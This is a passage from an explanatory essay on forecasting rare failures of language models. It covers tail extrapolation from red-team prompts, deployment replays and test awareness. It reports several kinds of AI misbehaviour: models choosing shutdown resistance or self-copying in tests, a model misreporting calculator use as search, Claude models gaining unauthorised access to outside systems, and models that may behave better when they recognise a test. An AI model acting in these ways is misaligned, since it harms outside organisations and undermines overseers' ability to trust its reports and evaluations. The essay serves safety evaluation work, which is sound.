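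The straight line corresponds to fixing ξ at zero in the generalised Pareto formula. This avoids having to estimate ξ, which caused most of the trouble in the severity example, but it requires assuming that ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues justify the assumption partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. They suggest that trying more prompts resembles further optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but the limit theorem would also allow a curve.

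They use the line to forecast three risks:

- **The worst prompt.** The forecast for the maximum per-prompt failure probability among n prompts is Q(n).
- **The share of dangerous prompts.** To find how many prompts fail with a probability above some limit, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the limit. The share is 1/n.
- **The chance of any failure.** If each of n prompts runs once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p_n). They simulate the n probabilities, using the evaluated prompts for most of the distribution and the line for the top 1/m.

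### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out a particular piece of information. The researchers tested four models, two of them base models without safety training. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for much larger sets.

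Most of these tests measured harm indirectly. For each substance, the researchers wrote one sentence containing the dangerous information and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, or a key word within it. This takes one pass through the model, with no sampling or labelling. But many other answers would be equally harmful, so the probability of one fixed sentence can be far below the true failure probability.

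A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions that developers give a model. A model counted as failing if it chose an answer in which the AI seeks power, resists shutdown or copies itself elsewhere. The table compares the straight line with a *log-normal fit*, which treats all the ψ scores as normally distributed. It shows average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

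| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of dangerous prompts, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of dangerous system prompts, misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight line was the more accurate in all five comparisons, though an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. For the worst prompt, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The line underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, so it erred more often on the side of caution.

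The errors for misaligned answers are small partly because many questions were easy to forecast. On questions where no evaluated system prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer to 50%, the error for the worst prompt rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged the probability of misaligned answers over groups of ten questions, or combined it in other ways, the two methods did about equally well.

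A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the responses that contained the key word anywhere. The average error in forecasting the worst prompt's probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in the larger set, the line predicted this 75% of the time.

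This is the most encouraging result, but a response can contain a key word without giving useful instructions. If people had read the responses instead, an evaluation set of just 100 prompts would have needed 10,000 labels. Jones and colleagues point out that only the highest probabilities affect the line, so testers could stop running a prompt once its probability looks unlikely to be among them. They also suggest importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed for this kind of probability.

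### Deciding which model should write the attacks

The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its computing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that wants the single most effective attack prompt. It can generate prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 10 to 100 times as many with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, extends each model's line to the number of prompts its budget allows, and picks the model with the higher forecast.

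The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 set-ups, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' best prompts differed in effectiveness by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. These gains are modest, but a bad forecast here only wastes some computing power, while a bad forecast of the risk from releasing a model could do much more damage.

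### Objections to the forecasts

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the evaluation set, but they defend the method by pointing to its past performance. In their own data, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets to reduce this chance variation cut the error for the share of dangerous prompts from 0.80 to 0.38, but a real team has only one evaluation set.

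They give no uncertainty estimates and list them as future work. By a rough calculation, the scale estimated from ten points has a relative standard error of at least about a third, even if the tail is perfectly exponential. In the example where the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts was 1.7%, moving the slope by one standard error either way changes the forecast to 0.5% or 4.4%. The ordinary bootstrap gives poor intervals here because it handles the highest few values badly.

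Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that using ten points also biases the forecast upwards. The fit treats the highest of m scores as a one-in-(m + 1) event, but on the plot's logarithmic scale that score is rarer on average, so the forecast scores rise too fast. If the tail is exactly straight and the larger set has 100 times as many prompts as the evaluation set, the average forecast is the score one would expect for a set 4.6 times as large as that one. If the larger set has 1,000 times as many prompts, the factor is nearly ten. This fits what Jones and colleagues saw in the red-teaming tests, where the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

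Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction for the bias, but much of the noise remains. In an example that extrapolates from 44 prompts to 891, the correction reduces the mean squared error by about 30%. No comparable method using only the ten highest scores could reduce the error by much more than half.

A more serious problem is that the evaluation set may lack a kind of prompt. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a set of 100,000 will contain about ten. Extrapolating the line from the smaller set might then give 1.7% for the worst prompt in the larger one, when the true figure is 90%. Estimating ξ instead of fixing it wouldn't help, because the ten points contain no information about the trick. Jones and colleagues accept that the evaluation set may miss the extreme tail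 and propose modelling whether it does.

The tests also reached at most three powers of ten beyond the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues reply that checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much, and that such a forecast needs only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes. The second claim is optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is three times as far on those axes as going from 1,000 to 100,000. If the tail bends steadily, the error in the score will be about nine times as large.

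The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Jones and colleagues suggest taking evaluation prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but concede that attackers may adapt.

### Later tests on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They defined failure as starting a response with an offensive word. They fitted lines to 44 messages at a time, forecast the worst case for larger sets, and repeated this 200 times for each of 11 open models.

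For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. The test is harsh because it uses fewer prompts than Jones and colleagues ever did and reports the worst size for each model. Still, a 246-fold underestimate on ordinary toxic messages is a reason not to use small evaluation sets.

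Larger evaluation sets didn't reliably solve the problem. On a similar measure of offensive words, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for ten times as many messages as they had evaluated. The average forecast was 2.5 scale units too low with 1,000 evaluated messages, 0.4 too high with 5,000 and 3.4 too high with 25,000. A team therefore can't make the forecast safe by adding a fixed margin. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute overestimates like these to an upper limit on some scores, which flattens the tail as scores approach it while the line keeps rising.

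Fitting the line to more points did not always help either, so the threshold trade-off also appears in real data. For a score measuring how unlikely each response was under a model, using 500 points instead of ten raised the average error from 1.1 to 6.6 scale units, because the line then covered a more curved part of the tail.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen prompts, but without extrapolating. They had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. Small changes in wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of answering harmfully was 5 in a trillion, but it rose to 0.15% when the request was reworded.

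They then estimated the failure probabilities of a random 30% of the rewordings and used these to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share F of the evaluated prompts has a failure probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F^n

The predictions were accurate, but this formula gives no chance of exceeding the highest probability already seen, so it can't replace a tail fit. The random split also put different wordings of the same request in both groups, which made the unseen prompts less new than they would be after release.

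### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's behaviour on common prompts gives no information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common prompts can work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its rare behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger "deployment" set, measure the line's error in predicting the larger set's highest scores, and train the model to reduce that error.

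A model could become more predictable by getting worse. In an early version, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version prevents this by using a prompt's score in training only when the change would lower its risk.

They tested the main version on a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error on passwords left out of training fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than six, though it lowered the highest risk about as much as the main version did.

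Training was harder on real prompts from WildChat. The first runs damaged the models so badly that they answered most ordinary prompts with strings of asterisks. Gentler training kept the model working and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of messages, reducing the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. All of this training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it saves effort only if the team will later make many forecasts from small sets.

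## From a measured rate to a claim about deployment

Even a perfect estimate of a failure rate applies only to the prompts, verdicts and test conditions used to produce it. Developers want to know what will happen after release, when people send prompts that nobody tested and share the ones that cause failures. A model may also behave differently when it isn't being tested.

### A rate belongs to its prompts

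In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, a harmless change of wording raised Phi-4's estimated failure probability on one request from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Suppose users choose equally often among 25 wordings, one of which fails 0.15% of the time while the other 24 almost never fail. The average failure probability is then 0.006%, about 12 million times the estimate for the safest wording. A team that labeled only responses to the safest wording would not discover this higher average, however many it labeled. If 1 wording in 25 is dangerous, the team needs to sample 74 wordings at random for a 95% chance of including a dangerous one.

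Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for a single prompt predicts behaviour in deployment poorly, but that estimates for many prompts can predict the risk from unseen ones. Their forecasts were accurate, but most of the unseen prompts were new wordings of requests they had already tested.

A simple bound shows what a larger change in prompts can do. Let P be the failure rate on the test prompts. Suppose no kind of prompt in the test is more than r times as common in deployment, and a share s of deployment prompts are of kinds missing from the test. If the model treats each kind of prompt as it did in the test, its failure rate in deployment is at most

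r × P + s

With a test rate P of 1 in 100,000, r = 3 and s = 0.1%, the bound is 0.103%, nearly all of it from the untested prompts. More labels would make the estimate of P more precise but wouldn't reduce s. The worst-prompt forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limitation.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can take its test prompts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

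1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and measure how often it occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers' own applications, so the results may not hold for those uses.

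In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about using a tool. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Across all releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

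The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in 7.

The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a better forecast than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Of the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially, the replay did better on 8, but a team doesn't know before release which kinds those will be.

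The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Too few labels can't explain a gap that large, because even if the forecast had come from only two cases in 120,000 replies, the exact 95% upper limit would have been about 6 per 100,000.

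Williams and colleagues traced the source of such errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and prompts were the same as in deployment, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay software and its imitation of tools. These flaws in the replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. But the models studied were successive versions of one product, and a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

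Agents are harder to replay because their actions can change files and outside systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real and a simulated version of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and a database of past tool responses.

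Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a companion analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such predictions to spot a common problem, but not to certify a precise limit.

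### Where the replay loses resolution

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimate, as in stratified labelling and importance sampling. They note that this wouldn't help if the old conversations never give the new model a chance to use the ability that causes the failure.

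OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, employees saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use. The audit that looks for new failures in replays had only one to find in the ChatGPT data, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and the researchers ran that check after the fact. Because that behaviour was fairly common, the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rare one.

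### Why rate times traffic isn't the chance of disaster

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of responses gives the expected number of failures. It doesn't show how those failures will be spread over time, which can matter more.

In the earlier example of one million responses a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate, independent failures average one a day. Failures could instead share a trigger, such as a faulty tool update. If the trigger occurs at random on 1 day in 1,000 and makes 0.1% of that day's responses fail, the long-run rate is still one in a million, but nearly every day has no failures and a few have about 1,000.

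| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | Nearly 100% | 31% |
| Chance of a day with 100 or more failures in a year | Practically zero | 31% |

Which case is worse depends on the harm. If a single failure could be catastrophic, independent failures are more dangerous because at least one is almost certain to happen within a year. If the company can deal with a few failures a day but not with hundreds, failures with a shared trigger are more dangerous.

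The shared trigger is also much harder to find by testing. Suppose a team labels 100,000 random responses from each of 30 days, three million in all, and finds no failures. If failures are independent, that result has a 5% chance when the true rate is one in a million. With the shared trigger, it has a 97% chance, because the trigger probably didn't occur in those 30 days. The number of days limits what the test can detect, just as the number of prompts does when testers run each prompt many times. Ruling out a trigger that occurs on 1 day in 1,000 takes 2,995 days without a failure, or more than eight years, however many responses people label each day. Causing likely triggers on purpose, for example by breaking a tool during a test, would be far quicker, but it only covers triggers that someone has thought of.

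Four real incidents had a common cause of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

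Anthropic found three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, so the company widened its search to about 481 million. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but that is of little use for predicting what the models would do the next time someone misconfigured a test, which depends on the rate among misconfigured tests.

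The wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. This bound assumes that any unknown incidents would be as easy to find as the known ones.

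Users can cause correlated failures too. Suppose a service gets a million messages a day, and on average one of them is a prompt that always produces a harmful answer. If someone posts that prompt online and 10,000 people try it the next day, the service will have about 10,000 failures that day instead of one, even though the original estimate was correct for the old mix of prompts.

### Errors that remain after any number of labels

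Random error shrinks as people label more outputs, but a systematic error stays the same size. If B is the systematic error and v is the variance of a single verdict, the typical total error with n independent labels is

√(B² + v/n)

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the oracle wrongly calls 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs a failure. The measured rate will be close to 2 in 10,000. The typical error is about 1.7 in 10,000 with 10,000 labels and 1.0 in 10,000 with a million, so a hundred times as many labels reduces the error by only about 40%. Checking the reported failures a second time could remove much of the remaining error.

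Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release may not reveal this problem. Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 graders on both the replayed and real conversations. If the graders wrongly flagged the same share of replies in each set, both rates would be too high and the forecast would still look accurate. Their results therefore show how well they can predict the graders' verdicts. Estimating the rate of real harm also requires knowing how often the graders are wrong.

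A model that recognises tests creates a different systematic error. If it holds back a share h of the failures it would produce in ordinary use, a test will measure a failure rate of

(1 − h) × P

If h is 90%, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would be measured as 1 in 10,000. Rechecking the verdicts can't correct this, because the outputs in the test really are harmless.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. Separate copies of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, or for any thoughts about how people were overseeing it. The "scheming" tests check whether a model covertly works against its developers or users, and the "reward-hacking" tests check whether it cheats to get a good score.

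| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning concerns oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

A model that can recognise a test may not act on it, so these figures leave a wide range for h. If GPT-5.2 held back failures only when its reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and failures would otherwise have been equally common across the samples, the scheming tests would understate the rate by about 27%. If it held them back whenever it could have recognised the test, only about one of the roughly 10,000 scheming samples would be informative. Labelling another 10,000 similar samples wouldn't narrow the range.

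Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem because they look so much like real use. The detector often relied on obvious clues in the older tests, such as exam-style questions. A more capable model might notice differences between replayed and real conversations that GPT-5.2 missed, so developers would need to repeat this check for each new model.

### Would the methods have found a higher risk?

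METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. Its reviewers thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. They also pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there might be more.

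Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk, which is sensible because such contexts work like the shared trigger above. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

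In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

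Their doubt about detection can be put in terms of statistical power. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass an assessment 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9%. A pass is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer can also show that the assessment would have caught a dangerous model. One way to show this is to train models with hidden faults and count how many the assessors find, though natural faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

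### What to report with a rate

Anthropic published its guidance on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations in November 2026. It uses these evaluations to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to work on next. It warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. It defines a safety evaluation as measuring both whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe that harm would be, so a count of failures alone leaves out part of what the evaluation should measure.

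Government evaluators have similar aims. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), members of an international network of evaluators ask evaluators to share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends a more practical test, which is to ask what an experiment measured and what claims that supports. For example, a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Even a good evaluation can be too narrow to support a broad claim, so Batalis doesn't see this as a criticism of evaluations.

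"The model passed our safety test" is too vague a claim about a rare failure. A useful report might state that people read one reply to each of 2,995 prompts, drawn at random from October's conversations, and found no usable instructions for making a weapon. It would give the resulting 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate and explain that the bound applies to prompts like October's. It would also give the readers' error rate, because if they catch only 90% of real failures, the bound rises to about 0.11%.

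The report should also include what the count of 2,995 can't show: which users and tools the sample left out, whether the replies came from many days or only a few, and how often the model could tell that it was in a test. If testers drew the prompts or outputs from an altered distribution, they should report the largest weights along with the estimate. A developer that publishes a forecast before release can measure the same behaviour afterwards with the same graders, as OpenAI did, and let outsiders see how far off the forecast was.
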